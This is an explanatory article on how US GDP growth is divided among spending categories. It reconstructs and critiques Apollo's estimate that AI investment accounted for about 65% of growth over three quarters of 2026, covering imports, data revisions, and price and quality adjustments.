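# Apollo's estimate that AI investment drove 65% of US GDP growth

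## How GDP growth is divided among kinds of spending

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Its growth, adjusted for price changes, is the usual measure of whether an economy is expanding. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a federal statistical agency, publishes US GDP every quarter, along with tables that divide its growth among kinds of spending. In November 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, estimated that one kind of spending, AI investment, accounted for about 65% of recent US growth.

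### The sum, and why imports come off it

The textbook way to add up GDP is by who buys the output:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is consumption, or household spending. I is investment, which includes new machinery, equipment and buildings, new homes, and additions to business inventories, but not purchases of shares. G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) puts C at $13.88 trillion, I at $3.58 trillion, G at $3.50 trillion, X at $2.57 trillion and M at $3.12 trillion in the second quarter of 2018, so GDP (C + I + G + X − M) was about $20.4 trillion.

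The equation is an identity, meaning it is always true because of how accountants define its terms.

The GDP formula subtracts imports (M) to cancel the foreign production already counted in consumption (C), investment and government spending. BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2022) calls imports a "counter-entry" for this reason. Many people misread the minus sign as meaning that imports shrink the economy. If a household buys an imported car for $30,000, C rises by $30,000, but nobody in the United States built the car, so M subtracts the same $30,000 and GDP doesn't change. If a US factory builds the car with $10,000 of foreign parts, C still rises by $30,000, M subtracts $10,000, and GDP rises by $20,000.

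BEA includes foreign goods in C and I because it wants those terms to measure everything that buyers in the country demand, and because the source data mostly do not separate domestic goods from foreign ones. It then subtracts imports separately, so each published investment line still includes imported goods. An investment line can therefore grow quickly while the domestic production behind it grows much less.

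Because of inventories, goods can be imported in one quarter and counted as consumption or fixed investment in a later one. BEA gives the example of $500 of imports that go straight into warehouses. Imports and inventories both rise by $500, and GDP does not change. When businesses draw $350 of older goods out of stock in the same quarter, inventories fall by $350, consumption and fixed investment together rise by $350, and GDP is again unchanged. Equipment spending can therefore surge without changing GDP if the equipment was already in a warehouse.

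### Real growth, and three ways to state it

BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), a chapter of the agency's handbook, uses apples to illustrate the difference between current-dollar and real growth. Shoppers buy 10 apples at $0.20 each in one year and 20 at $0.25 each in the next. Spending rises from $2 to $5, so growth in current dollars is 150%. Real growth is 100%, because the number of apples only doubled.

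BEA has no count of units sold for most goods, so it calculates real spending by dividing dollars spent by a price index, which measures price change and equals 100 in a reference year. If the index is 112, $14 of spending becomes $12.50 of real spending ($14 ÷ 1.12). Real growth therefore depends on the price index as much as on the spending. The index is hard to get right for computers because next year's machine is usually better, and statisticians have to decide how much of its price reflects the improvement.

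Adjusting for inflation also makes a noticeable difference for the economy as a whole. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

"Annual rate" needs some care. It is the growth there would be over a year if the quarter's pace lasted for four quarters, with compounding:

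annual rate = (GDP this quarter ÷ GDP last quarter)⁴ − 1

If something grows from $100 to $105 in a quarter, its quarterly growth rate is 5% and its annual rate is 21.6%, which is 5% growth compounded over four quarters. Taking the fourth root of the annual growth factor converts it back to a quarterly one. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at a 3.4% annual rate, which means the economy grew about 0.8% over the three months.

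Cumulative growth is the total change over several quarters, not converted to an annual rate. As of the end of October 2026, BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists GDP growth at annual rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and 3.4% for the first three quarters of the year. These correspond to quarterly growth of about 0.62%, 0.55% and 0.84%, which compounds to 2.0% over the nine months, equivalent to an annual rate of 2.7%. Dividing a cumulative contribution by the 2.7% annual rate understates its share of growth, and dividing an annual-rate contribution by the 2.0% cumulative growth overstates it.

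### What a contribution is

A contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of real GDP growth that the accounts assign to one category of spending. To a good approximation,

contribution ≈ (the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter) × (the category's real growth)

An invented economy has a GDP of $1,000 billion. Over one quarter, consumption grows a little, spending on computers jumps, imports rise slightly, and everything else stays flat.

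| Category | Previous quarter ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Real growth in the quarter | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 700 | 70% | 1% | 0.7 |
| Computers | 20 | 2% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Other investment | 180 | 18% | 0% | 0 |
| Government | 150 | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Exports | 150 | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Imports | −200 | −20% | 1% | −0.2 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1.0 |

Computers make up 2% of this economy but contributed half of its growth, because a small category that grows very fast can contribute as much as a huge one that barely grows. Consumption contributed 70% of growth in the same quarter. These two shares add up to 120%, and imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP, bring the total back to 100%. Because of that subtraction, two categories can each account for most of the growth.

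Annual rates can also distort the split. The invented economy grew 1% in the quarter, or 4.1% at an annual rate, and computers contributed half of that, or 2.0 points. Converting the computers' own growth to an annual rate first gives a higher figure: 25% a quarter compounds to 144% a year, and 2% of 144% is 2.9 points, or 71% of growth. This happens because compounding increases high growth rates proportionally more than low ones, so it is safer to work out the contribution at the quarterly rate and then scale it. BEA adjusts its own quarterly contributions so that they are consistent with GDP growth at an annual rate.

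BEA's exact formula differs from the short one in its weights. The short formula values everything at the previous quarter's prices. BEA uses the prices of both quarters, after taking general inflation out of the later ones:

contribution of i = 100 × wᵢ × (change in the quantity of i) ÷ (sum over all categories of w × previous quantity)

where wᵢ is the old price of i plus its new price divided by the change in the overall price index. BEA then "chains" the results, multiplying each period's growth onto the last, so that the weights keep moving with prices.

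In the handbook's full example, apples go from 10 to 20, oranges go from 30 to 20, and the price of oranges doubles from $0.10 to $0.20. Under the short formula, apples contribute 40 points and oranges −20, for growth of 20%. Under the exact formula, apples contribute 34.5 points and oranges −21.8, for growth of 12.7%. Prices seldom change that much from one quarter to the next, and when they don't, the short formula is close enough for most purposes.

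BEA also publishes real spending in "chained dollars", which are scaled to the prices of a reference year (2017 in the handbook). BEA warns that these levels overstate the importance to growth of goods with fast-growing output and sharply falling prices, such as computers. The chained-dollar components of GDP also do not add up to the total. Dividing the rise in real computer spending by the rise in real GDP, both in chained dollars, therefore does not give computers' contribution to growth, which should be calculated using shares of current-dollar spending.

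### Where AI spending sits in the accounts

BEA has no category for AI. It sorts private fixed investment, meaning spending on assets that last more than a year, by type of product. The main business groups are structures, equipment and intellectual property products, as set out in BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019). People who estimate AI investment pick lines from these groups, usually some of the following:

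- Computers and peripheral equipment, which includes servers. This line appears separately even in the expanded GDP table that DBnomics' *Table 1.5.6. Real Gross Domestic Product, Expanded Detail, Chained Dollars* (2025) reproduces.
- Communications equipment, such as the networking gear that links servers.
- Software, whether a business buys it or writes its own. BEA treats all software purchases as investment, even where a company books them as a running cost. Software that comes bundled inside a computer stays with the computer, according to the notes in BEA's *Relation of Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products (by type)* (2017).
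- Research and development (R&D), the cost of finding new or better products and processes. To avoid counting the same work twice, BEA leaves software development out of R&D and puts it under software.
- Data center structures: the building, together with the plumbing, heating and electrical systems that are part of it.

BEA's list of structure types had no line for data centers in DBnomics' *Table 5.4.5. Private Fixed Investment in Structures by Type* (2024). Anyone relying on that table has to take data center construction from another source, use a broader category, or leave the buildings out.

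None of these lines covers only AI. A server that runs a payroll system is counted in the same line as a server that trains a language model. *Information Processing Equipment and Software in the National Accounts* lists instruments, photocopiers and office machines under the broader heading "information processing equipment". The lines also miss some spending on AI hardware, because BEA excludes from investment the semiconductors and computer parts that businesses use for repairs.

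Using narrower lines helps with this, but BEA says its most detailed investment estimates are of significantly lower quality, so it keeps them in separate "underlying detail" tables. They are more often based on judgment, weaker source data, or the trend of the larger category.

### Advance, second and third estimates

BEA publishes an advance estimate about a month after a quarter ends, followed by second and third estimates at intervals of about a month (BEA 2024). According to BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*, the advance estimate uses projections where data are not yet available, and the later estimates replace some of those projections with data. Every fall, an annual update adds fuller sources, such as annual surveys and tax data, and can revise at least the previous five years. The 2026 update began on September 30, the date BEA had given in July in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter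 2026* (2026).

BEA occasionally departs from this sequence. After the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, it published one "initial" estimate of third-quarter GDP in place of the advance and second estimates (*Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)*, 2025).

GDP growth figures can change a lot, as recent quarters show. The table gives real GDP growth at annual rates from BEA's releases, except for the latest figure for the end of 2025, which comes from a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

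| Quarter | Advance | Second | Third | After the 2026 annual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% (same release) |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | not yet out | – |

The upward revision of 0.9 point for the third quarter of 2026 is large but not extraordinary. BEA (2021) calculated from past revisions that, nine times in ten, the second estimate should fall between 0.94 point below the advance estimate and 1.14 points above it. Contributions to growth are revised along with the total, and BEA attributed the 0.9 point mainly to investment and consumer spending. Both the numerator and the denominator of a share of growth calculated from the advance estimate can therefore change within a month.

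### Contribution and cause

BEA explains its contribution tables with an example from the fourth quarter of 2003, when real GDP grew 3.6% and consumer spending accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that growth. BEA says that if consumer spending had not changed, GDP would have grown 1.4%.

Subtracting a category's contribution from total growth is correct arithmetic, but it shows what would have happened without that spending only if nothing else in the sum would have changed, which is a strong assumption. In the invented economy, removing the boom in computers lowers growth from 1% to 0.5% on paper. But if some of the computers came from abroad, imports would have risen less without the boom, and the loss would be smaller than half a point. The loss would also shrink if the electricians and credit used to install the computers had gone into apartment blocks instead. It would grow if the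 installers' wages had paid for part of the rise in consumption. All of these possibilities are compatible with the same table, and choosing between them requires evidence about how people and firms would have behaved without the boom.

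## What Apollo calculated

The estimate comes from Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, published on November 19, 2026 in *The Daily Spark*, Slok's short daily note on markets and the US economy. Slok writes that AI investment "added roughly 1.3 percentage points" to real GDP growth over three quarters, or about 65% of cumulative growth of roughly 2%. Software and computers contributed the most.

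The sentence doesn't mention any other category of spending, a data source or the treatment of imports, so it's unclear exactly what Slok counted. But BEA's figures narrow the possibilities, because only a limited amount of business spending grew fast enough to add up to 1.3 points.

### The period and the units

The period is easy to confirm. The latest GDP figures when Slok wrote were in BEA's advance estimate for the third quarter, which was three weeks old. On those figures the economy grew 2.0% over the first three quarters of 2026, which matches his total. If Slok's three quarters had started and ended one quarter earlier, the total would have been only 1.2%, because the economy hardly grew at the end of 2025. He must have measured from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. (Six days after the note, BEA raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.)

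Both of Slok's numbers are cumulative. At an annual rate, the contribution is about 1.7 points (1.3 × 4/3) and growth is about 2.7%, so the share is the same. But news reports nearly always quote annual rates, such as the third quarter's 3.4%, and dividing Slok's cumulative 1.3 points by that rate gives a meaningless share of 38%.

The 65% is also less precise than it looks. "Roughly 1.3" could be anything from 1.25 to 1.35, and "roughly 2%" anything from about 1.9% to 2.1%, so the share could be as low as 60% (1.25 ÷ 2.1) or as high as 71% (1.35 ÷ 1.9). BEA's growth rates compound to 2.02%, and using that as the denominator narrows the range to between 62% and 67%. These ranges account only for rounding, and errors in the data and doubts about the categories add further uncertainty.

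Three quarters is an unusual period, but a full year would probably have given Slok a higher share. BEA (2026) lists contributions to GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 of 0.23 point from equipment and 0.29 point from intellectual property products, the group that includes software. Those are annual rates, so together they come to about 0.13 point over the quarter. GDP grew by about 0.05% in that quarter. If all of the 0.13 point was AI investment, the share for the four quarters would be 1.43 ÷ 2.07, or 69%. If only a third of it was, the share would still rise slightly.

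### Which spending reaches 1.3 points

BEA's investment tables have lines named "software" and "computers," which suggests that Slok worked from those tables. Apollo has also measured AI spending using the capital spending of hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run the largest data centers. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* for a chart comparing the AI buildout with the railroads and other historical booms. They show that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend $892 billion in 2026. Company totals like this include data centers in other countries, so they can't be used directly to calculate US GDP growth.

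BEA publishes contributions at annual rates, so the three quarterly figures for AI investment must sum to about 5.2 points (1.3 × 4) to give a cumulative 1.3 points.

BEA's table shows that business investment added 1.39 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, with equipment adding 0.88, intellectual property products adding 0.70 and structures subtracting 0.19. Business investment grew at a 10.4% rate that quarter, so each 1% of growth was worth about 0.13 point, a ratio that gives approximate contributions for the other two quarters. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports a 12.7% growth rate for the third quarter, which makes about 1.7 points.

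The economist Justin Wolfers's breakdown of the third quarter in *Unpacking a Datapalooza* (2026) fits this. He attributes 3.3 of the 3.4 percentage points of growth to investment of all kinds. Inventories accounted for about half of the 3.3 points, and business investment for most of the rest.

Business investment's contribution in the second quarter can be estimated by subtraction. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) puts the combined growth of consumer spending and private fixed investment at 4.6%, or about 3.9 percentage points of GDP growth at the first quarter's weights. Consumer spending grew 3.8%, the same as in the third quarter, and accounts for about 2.6 of those points. Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) puts growth in home building at 2.8%, which accounts for another 0.1. That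 leaves about 1.2 points for business investment.

| Quarter of 2026 | All business investment | Equipment and intellectual property only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Second | about 1.2 | about 1.4 |
| Third | about 1.7 | about 1.9 |
| Sum, at annual rates | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Cumulative contribution (sum ÷ 4) | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

The last column is higher because it leaves out structures, which were shrinking. Its figures for the second and third quarters are based on a guess that structures kept subtracting 0.2 point, as they had in the first. Baker does report that construction other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025.

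The first-quarter row is the least reliable because it uses BEA's first estimate, from April, which put growth for that quarter at 2.0%. Slok would have had the September revision, which put it at 2.5%. If all of the extra half point came from AI investment, both cumulative figures would rise by about 0.1, and the second would be just over 1.3.

Slok's number is only just possible, because AI investment would have to account for practically all the growth in equipment and intellectual property investment, a category that also includes trucks, factory machinery, pharmaceutical research and films. Baker offers some support for this. He calls the growth in investment "almost entirely an AI story" and notes that real spending on other types of equipment has barely risen in two years. If spending on some of those other types fell, AI investment could have contributed more to growth than the category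 as a whole.

A narrower definition probably falls short of 5.2 points. Wolfers puts the contribution of information processing equipment, which covers computers and communications gear, at just under 1 point in the third quarter. Software grew at a 9.6% rate, and if it makes up about half of intellectual property products, it added roughly another 0.3, for a total of between 1.2 and 1.3 points. The first two quarters would then have to contribute about 4 points, but in the table above all equipment and intellectual property contributed only 3 in those quarters. Slok's list therefore probably includes more than computers and software, most likely research and development or data center buildings.

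He could also have arrived at 1.3 by averaging the three annual-rate contributions. The matching growth rate would then be 2.7% and the share would be 48%. A narrow list of computers and software could plausibly average 1.3, but Apollo's wording describes a cumulative contribution. Or he might have divided changes in chained dollars, a method BEA warns against because it can exaggerate the role of computers. The summary sentence supports neither guess. Anyone with the full list of categories could check the sum in BEA's interactive online tables, which in April 2026 replaced the PDF and spreadsheet tables that BEA used to issue with each release.

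### Imports have to stay in

Slok's 1.3 points must be a gross contribution, one that still includes imported servers and chips. In the reconstruction, even the broadest selection of categories reaches only 1.2 or 1.3 points before subtracting imports, so subtracting them would bring the total below Slok's figure.

In the first quarter, imported goods of all kinds took 2.43 points off growth in BEA's table, while equipment and intellectual property added 1.58 points. Many of those imports had nothing to do with AI, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. Real imports rose at a 19.7% rate in the third quarter, which Baker attributes mainly to computer chips and related products. Economists who have matched the categories more carefully also find a big offset. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), describes AI investment's contribution after imports as "more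 modest". Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) compares computer and software investment with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors, and concludes that the imports offset a large part of the investment.

Leaving imports in is common practice. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, did so in one version of a similar calculation for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Tech investment accounted for 50.2% of growth when he counted all information processing equipment, software and data center construction, and for 44% when he counted only computers and software. He labels these figures as before imports and also gives a version that subtracts them. Apollo's summary has no such label, and a reader who doesn't know how GDP is calculated will naturally take "65% of GDP growth" to mean 65% of the growth in what Americans produced.

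### From "added" to "drove"

Slok uses the verb "added" in his summary, which fairly describes a contribution to growth. His title uses "powers", which implies that the spending caused the growth. The causal claim therefore began with Apollo, before journalists read the note.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) goes a little further than Apollo did. The headline uses "added", but in the text Slok describes AI investment as "a leading driver of recent growth". The article also omits the three-quarter period, the 2% growth figure and the 65% share. Without them, a reader can't tell whether 1.3 points is a lot, and will probably take it for an annual rate. A few lines later, the article cites a Federal Reserve finding that equipment and intellectual property investment was about 0.8 percentage point higher as a share of GDP in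 early 2026 than in 2024. The Fed figure is a rise in investment's share of GDP, while Slok's is a contribution to growth, but they look comparable because both are in percentage points.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, reports that "AI equipment spending" rose 37.4% in the third quarter. That figure is the annualized growth of BEA's line for computers and related equipment, which covers all uses, not just AI. The increase over the quarter itself was about 8%.

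By Apollo's arithmetic, consumer spending accounted for 77% of growth in the same period in which AI investment accounted for 65%. Consumer spending contributed about 1.1, 2.6 and 2.6 points at annual rates in the three quarters, which makes roughly 1.55 points of the 2.0% cumulative growth. As in the invented economy, the two shares can add up to more than 100% because imports are subtracted separately. The 65% figure therefore doesn't establish that the economy would barely have grown without AI, though the word "drove" may suggest it. Subtracting AI investment's 1.3 points leaves 0.7% growth over nine months, or a little under 1% a year, which does sound like stagnation. But subtracting consumer spending as well leaves the economy shrinking, on paper, by about 0.8%.

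Wolfers makes the same kind of calculation as Slok but is more careful about what it means. In another post on his newsletter, Platypus Economics, he attributes more than three-fifths of GDP growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, which is only about 4–5% of the economy. He warns that this accounting breakdown is "not a clean counterfactual", meaning that it does not show how the economy would have done without AI. Rainey quotes Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, as saying of the third-quarter data that the AI buildout supports the economy but is "not the only thing driving economic growth".

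### Apollo's interest in the buildout

Apollo is an investment firm that manages other people's money, including retirement savings, and lends much of it to companies. AI infrastructure has become a large part of that business. On October 30, 2026, Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that SpaceX was raising $40 billion from Apollo to buy GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for its growing cloud business. On November 20, the day after Slok's note, EconoTimes reported that Apollo and Goldman Sachs had priced about $44 billion of SpaceX notes, a form of debt, after enlarging the deal in response to strong demand. The money will pay for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and related equipment, which are due in the first half of 2027, and the leases should begin after that. Those chips cannot have contributed to the 1.3 points, but Apollo has an obvious interest in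 investors believing that the buildout is important and will last.

Slok has argued publicly for this kind of financing. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a talk for the European Central Bank in June, Slok (2026) said that pension funds and insurers are a steadier source of money for data centers than banks, whose depositors can withdraw overnight. He suggested that the pension and insurance money going into data centers might prove "structurally necessary". He also said that public markets deserved at least as much scrutiny as private markets, where Apollo does much of its lending. But he warned that if AI disappoints, shares and AI-linked debt could fall quickly and across many portfolios at once.

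Apollo's October chart book has a disclaimer that its authors' opinions do not necessarily reflect the firm's. Slok has published research that doesn't help to sell AI debt. He found in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, published in October, that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside tech.

If AI investment contributed 1.3 points on a given definition, that is true regardless of who did the calculation, and anyone can repeat it with BEA's public data. But a financial interest can affect the choices made before and after the calculation. Slok's estimate doesn't subtract imports, it probably uses a broad list of categories, and its title has a causal verb. Each of these makes AI look more important and is a reason to check the figure before relying on it. As far as the data show, however, the choice of period slightly lowered the share.

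People without Apollo's interest read the data in much the same way. Wolfers's three-fifths is close to Slok's 65%, though it covers a longer period. Baker, who thinks AI is a bubble, also concludes that growth depends on the AI boom, and he worries that the economy would be vulnerable if the boom collapsed.

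## How prices and revisions change the figure

On November 25, 2026, BEA's second estimate raised third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, so Slok's 65% share has to be recalculated with a new denominator. The numerator has also changed, because Slok names software as one of the two largest parts of AI investment's contribution, and software led the upward revision to investment, according to Webindia123's *US GDP growth revised sharply upwards to 4.3% in third quarter* (2026).

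IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that BEA attributed the software revision mainly to revised producer-price data. Producer prices are the prices companies receive for what they sell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects them every month and revises them about four months later to include late and corrected replies. BEA then uses them to convert business spending on software into real, or inflation-adjusted, investment.

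The main change for software was in BEA's estimate of how much each dollar bought. Brown attributes the revision partly to business investment "fueled by the AI buildout and software investment", which sounds as if companies had bought more than BEA first thought.

### How a lower price index raises growth

Suppose businesses spend $100 billion on software in one quarter and $103 billion in the next. The first price data show software prices rising 1%, and the revised data show them falling 1%. Software is a little under 3% of the US economy, which this example rounds to 3%.

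| | First price data | Revised price data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending this quarter | $103 billion | $103 billion |
| Price index (previous quarter = 100) | 101 | 99 |
| Real spending (dollars ÷ index × 100) | $102 billion | $104 billion |
| Real growth in the quarter | 2% | 4% |
| Contribution to GDP growth in the quarter | 0.06 point | 0.12 point |
| The same at an annual rate | 0.24 point | 0.48 point |

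If companies spend the same amount, lowering the price index by two points doubles software's real growth and adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annualized GDP growth.

The actual revision to software prices may have been about this large. BEA raised third-quarter growth in current dollars by 0.6 point, from 5.6% to 6.2%, and real growth by 0.9 point. The extra 0.3 point came from a downward revision to prices. BEA's price index for gross domestic purchases covers everything that households, businesses and governments in the country buy. BEA cut the rise in that index from 3.0% to 2.7% but left the rise in consumer prices at 2.1%, so the cut must have come from things that businesses and governments buy. If it came entirely from software, BEA lowered software inflation by about 10 points at an annual rate (0.3 ÷ 0.03), or about 2.5% over the quarter. Because the published rates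 are rounded, the annual figure could easily be 7 or 13.

Gross domestic income (GDI) provides a partial check on the higher growth figure. It adds up the wages, profits and other incomes earned from producing GDP, and in principle the two totals are equal. BEA's first estimate of real GDI growth in the third quarter was 4.4%, much closer to 4.3% than to 3.4%. But BEA adjusts GDI for inflation using GDP prices, so if the new software prices are wrong, real GDI is wrong too. GDI is therefore evidence for the extra dollars in the revision, but not for the lower prices.

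### Apollo's share after the revision

With the third quarter at 4.3%, growth over the first three quarters of 2026 compounds to 2.24%, up from 2.02%. If AI investment still contributed 1.3 points, its share falls from 64% to 58%. (Slok's rounder numbers give a fall from 65% to 59%.)

That calculation keeps the numerator fixed, but it should rise too. The share would stay the same only if AI investment made up about 65% of the 0.9-point revision, or nearly 0.6 point. Because it's unclear which categories Slok counted, an outsider can only estimate a range for his new numerator.

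The lower limit is no change. A rough upper limit comes from BEA's figures for consumer spending and private fixed investment, which together grew at a 5.8% rate, up from 4.9% in the advance estimate. They make up about 85% of GDP, so they account for a little under 0.8 point of the 0.9-point revision, or about 0.2 point of cumulative growth. Any upward revision to AI investment is part of that 0.2 point, but is unlikely to be all of it, because BEA also raised consumer spending.

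| AI investment's part of the revision | New cumulative contribution | New share of 2.24% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 points | 58% |
| A third | 1.37 points | 61% |
| Half | 1.41 points | 63% |
| All of the revision to consumer spending and fixed investment | 1.50 points | 67% |

The evidence on prices favors the second row. Lower prices account for about a third of the revision, and software was probably most of that. If BEA also found that businesses had spent more dollars on software and computers, the share would be a little higher. A figure in the low 60s is therefore the best estimate, slightly below Slok's. (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that BEA raised AI-related imports too, but a gross contribution ignores them.)

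Webindia123 lists computer software and accessories among the goods behind the upward revision to consumer spending. BEA counts household purchases of these goods as consumption, so they raise total growth without raising AI investment, even if the software is an AI product.

### Revisions before and after November

The September update changed the share by more than the November revision did. The first row of the table uses the lower growth figures for the first two quarters from BEA's August release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Every row keeps AI investment's contribution at 1.3 points to show how changes in total growth alone affect the share.

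| Growth figures used | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Cumulative growth | Share at 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August figures for Q1 and Q2, advance estimate for Q3 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 1.74% | 75% |
| Figures available to Slok | 2.5% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 2.02% | 64% |
| Figures after November 25 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.24% | 58% |

Nobody could have published the 75% figure, because the advance estimate for the third quarter came out after the September update. The update probably also changed AI investment's contribution. But the same 1.3 points can be three-quarters of growth or less than three-fifths, depending on the month someone downloads the data.

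BEA can also revise software investment down, as it did for the fourth quarter of 2025 after receiving new data from the Census Bureau's quarterly survey of service companies. That survey measures revenue, so the revision corrected the dollar amount spent. Estimates of software investment can therefore be wrong about how much businesses spent or how much software the money bought, and BEA learns about these errors at different times.

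EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026) reports that President Trump called the advance estimate "fake" and demanded an investigation. He offered no evidence of manipulation, and the size of the revision isn't evidence of it either. In *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, Wolfers (2026) checked old GDP data kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found changes at least this large in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, or about 13%. Wolfers also points out that the revision barely changes the estimated size of the economy. If output was $100 in the second quarter, the advance estimate put it at $100.84 in the third and the second estimate at $101.06.

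Those 22 cents matter much more to Slok's calculation, because he divides by growth, not by the size of the economy. Between 1999 and 2025, the second estimate differed from the advance estimate by an average of 0.5 point, up or down, according to a BEA guide that EconoTimes cites. A change of that size in one quarter moves cumulative growth by about 0.12 point. With the numerator fixed, Slok's share would have been about 61% or 68%. BEA will publish its third estimate for the quarter on December 23, and later annual updates can revise all three quarters again.

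### How statisticians adjust prices for quality

Some questions about prices depend on what counts as the same product, so more data won't settle them. The simplest way to measure inflation is to follow the price of an identical item from month to month. This works for a bag of sugar but not for servers, because manufacturers replace last year's model with a faster one, and part of any price difference between the two is for the extra speed.

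Suppose businesses buy 1,000 servers for $10 million one year and 1,000 servers that are twice as fast for $15 million the next.

| Treatment of the extra speed | Price index | Real spending in the second year | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 150 | $10 million | 0% |
| Value it at 40% of the old price | 107 | $14 million | 40% |
| Count one new server as two old ones | 75 | $20 million | 100% |

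The dollars and the machines are the same in every row.

If sellers offer both models at the same time, statisticians can use the overlap method, which compares their prices directly. If the new server costs 40% more than the old one in the same month, they can take 40% as the value of the improvement. The method assumes that buyers who can choose freely will pay extra only for what the extra quality is worth to them.

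A hedonic price index estimates the same thing statistically, from many models with different features. A simple version is:

log(price) = a + b₁ × log(speed) + b₂ × log(memory) + c × (1 if sold in the later period, 0 if not)

Here b₁ and b₂ measure how much buyers pay for speed and memory, and c measures how much prices changed for a machine with the same features. If c is −0.10, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 10%. BEA began using a hedonic index for computers in 1985, after joint research with IBM. Such adjustments are a large part of why official computer prices fell much more over the decades than the price of a typical machine.

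### Why AI chips and software are hard to price

A hedonic index needs many models, many sellers and features that determine what a product is worth. The market for AI chips has few of each. Nvidia sells most of the leading chips and releases few models, and the largest buyers negotiate their prices privately. Google designs chips for its own data centers, and many of those never have a market price.

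The speed gain from a new AI chip is also hard to measure. Manufacturers often quote speeds for low-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer digits per number. Some AI tasks tolerate this better than others. A chip may be four times as fast on those calculations but only twice as fast on a job limited by how quickly data moves in and out of memory. Buyers increasingly pay for whole racks of chips with networking and cooling built in, and a rack's speed depends on how well the parts work together. If the price index misses some of the improvement, it overstates inflation and understates real AI investment.

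Shortages can cause the opposite error. When buyers can't get enough of the newest chip, its price includes a scarcity premium, which the overlap method counts as quality. The index then understates inflation, so real investment is overstated. Since new chips have been much better and very scarce, it isn't obvious which error is larger.

Software prices are hard to measure for other reasons. Vendors update subscription products continually, so there may be no old and new version to compare, and a higher monthly fee may or may not reflect new features. Software that a company writes for its own use has no market price, so BEA values it at what it cost to produce and adjusts for inflation largely with an index of costs such as programmers' pay. If a programmer on the same salary starts using an AI tool and finishes twice as much work, the total cost is unchanged, so measured real investment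 barely changes. The accounts would then understate AI's contribution to growth.

For the November revision, BEA had better data on the prices that software companies charged, but it still has to judge how much the software improved.

### Computers became more expensive in 2026

For decades, falling prices made real computer investment grow faster than the dollars businesses spent on it. In 2026 the effect reversed. Using the advance estimate, Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, or about 3.1% over the three months. He attributes the rise to demand for chips and related technology.

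In the same data, real investment in information processing equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). If prices in the whole category rose as fast as computer prices, dollar spending grew at a 55% annual rate (1.374 × 1.131 = 1.55). Over the three months, spending would then have risen 11.7% and real investment 8.3%, so more than a quarter of the increase in spending would have gone to higher prices.

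Wolfers put this category's contribution to real growth at just under 1 percentage point. In current dollars the contribution would be about 1.3 points, but total growth is also higher, 5.6% against 3.4% in the advance estimate. The category's share is about 24% of current-dollar growth and about 28% of real growth. Dividing the rise in dollar spending by real GDP growth mixes the two measures and gives 39%.

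The price rise also meant that AI investment added less to real growth than the same budgets would once have added. If prices had instead fallen at a 5% annual rate, the same dollars would have bought 13% more equipment over the quarter, and the contribution would have been about 1.5 points. This calculation holds spending fixed, though companies might have spent a different amount at lower prices. Because it removes the price rise, Slok's real figure understates how quickly AI budgets grew. Dollar spending is the better measure for financial questions, such as how much companies must borrow, while the real figure is the right measure of how much more equipment the economy installed, provided that the price index is accurate.

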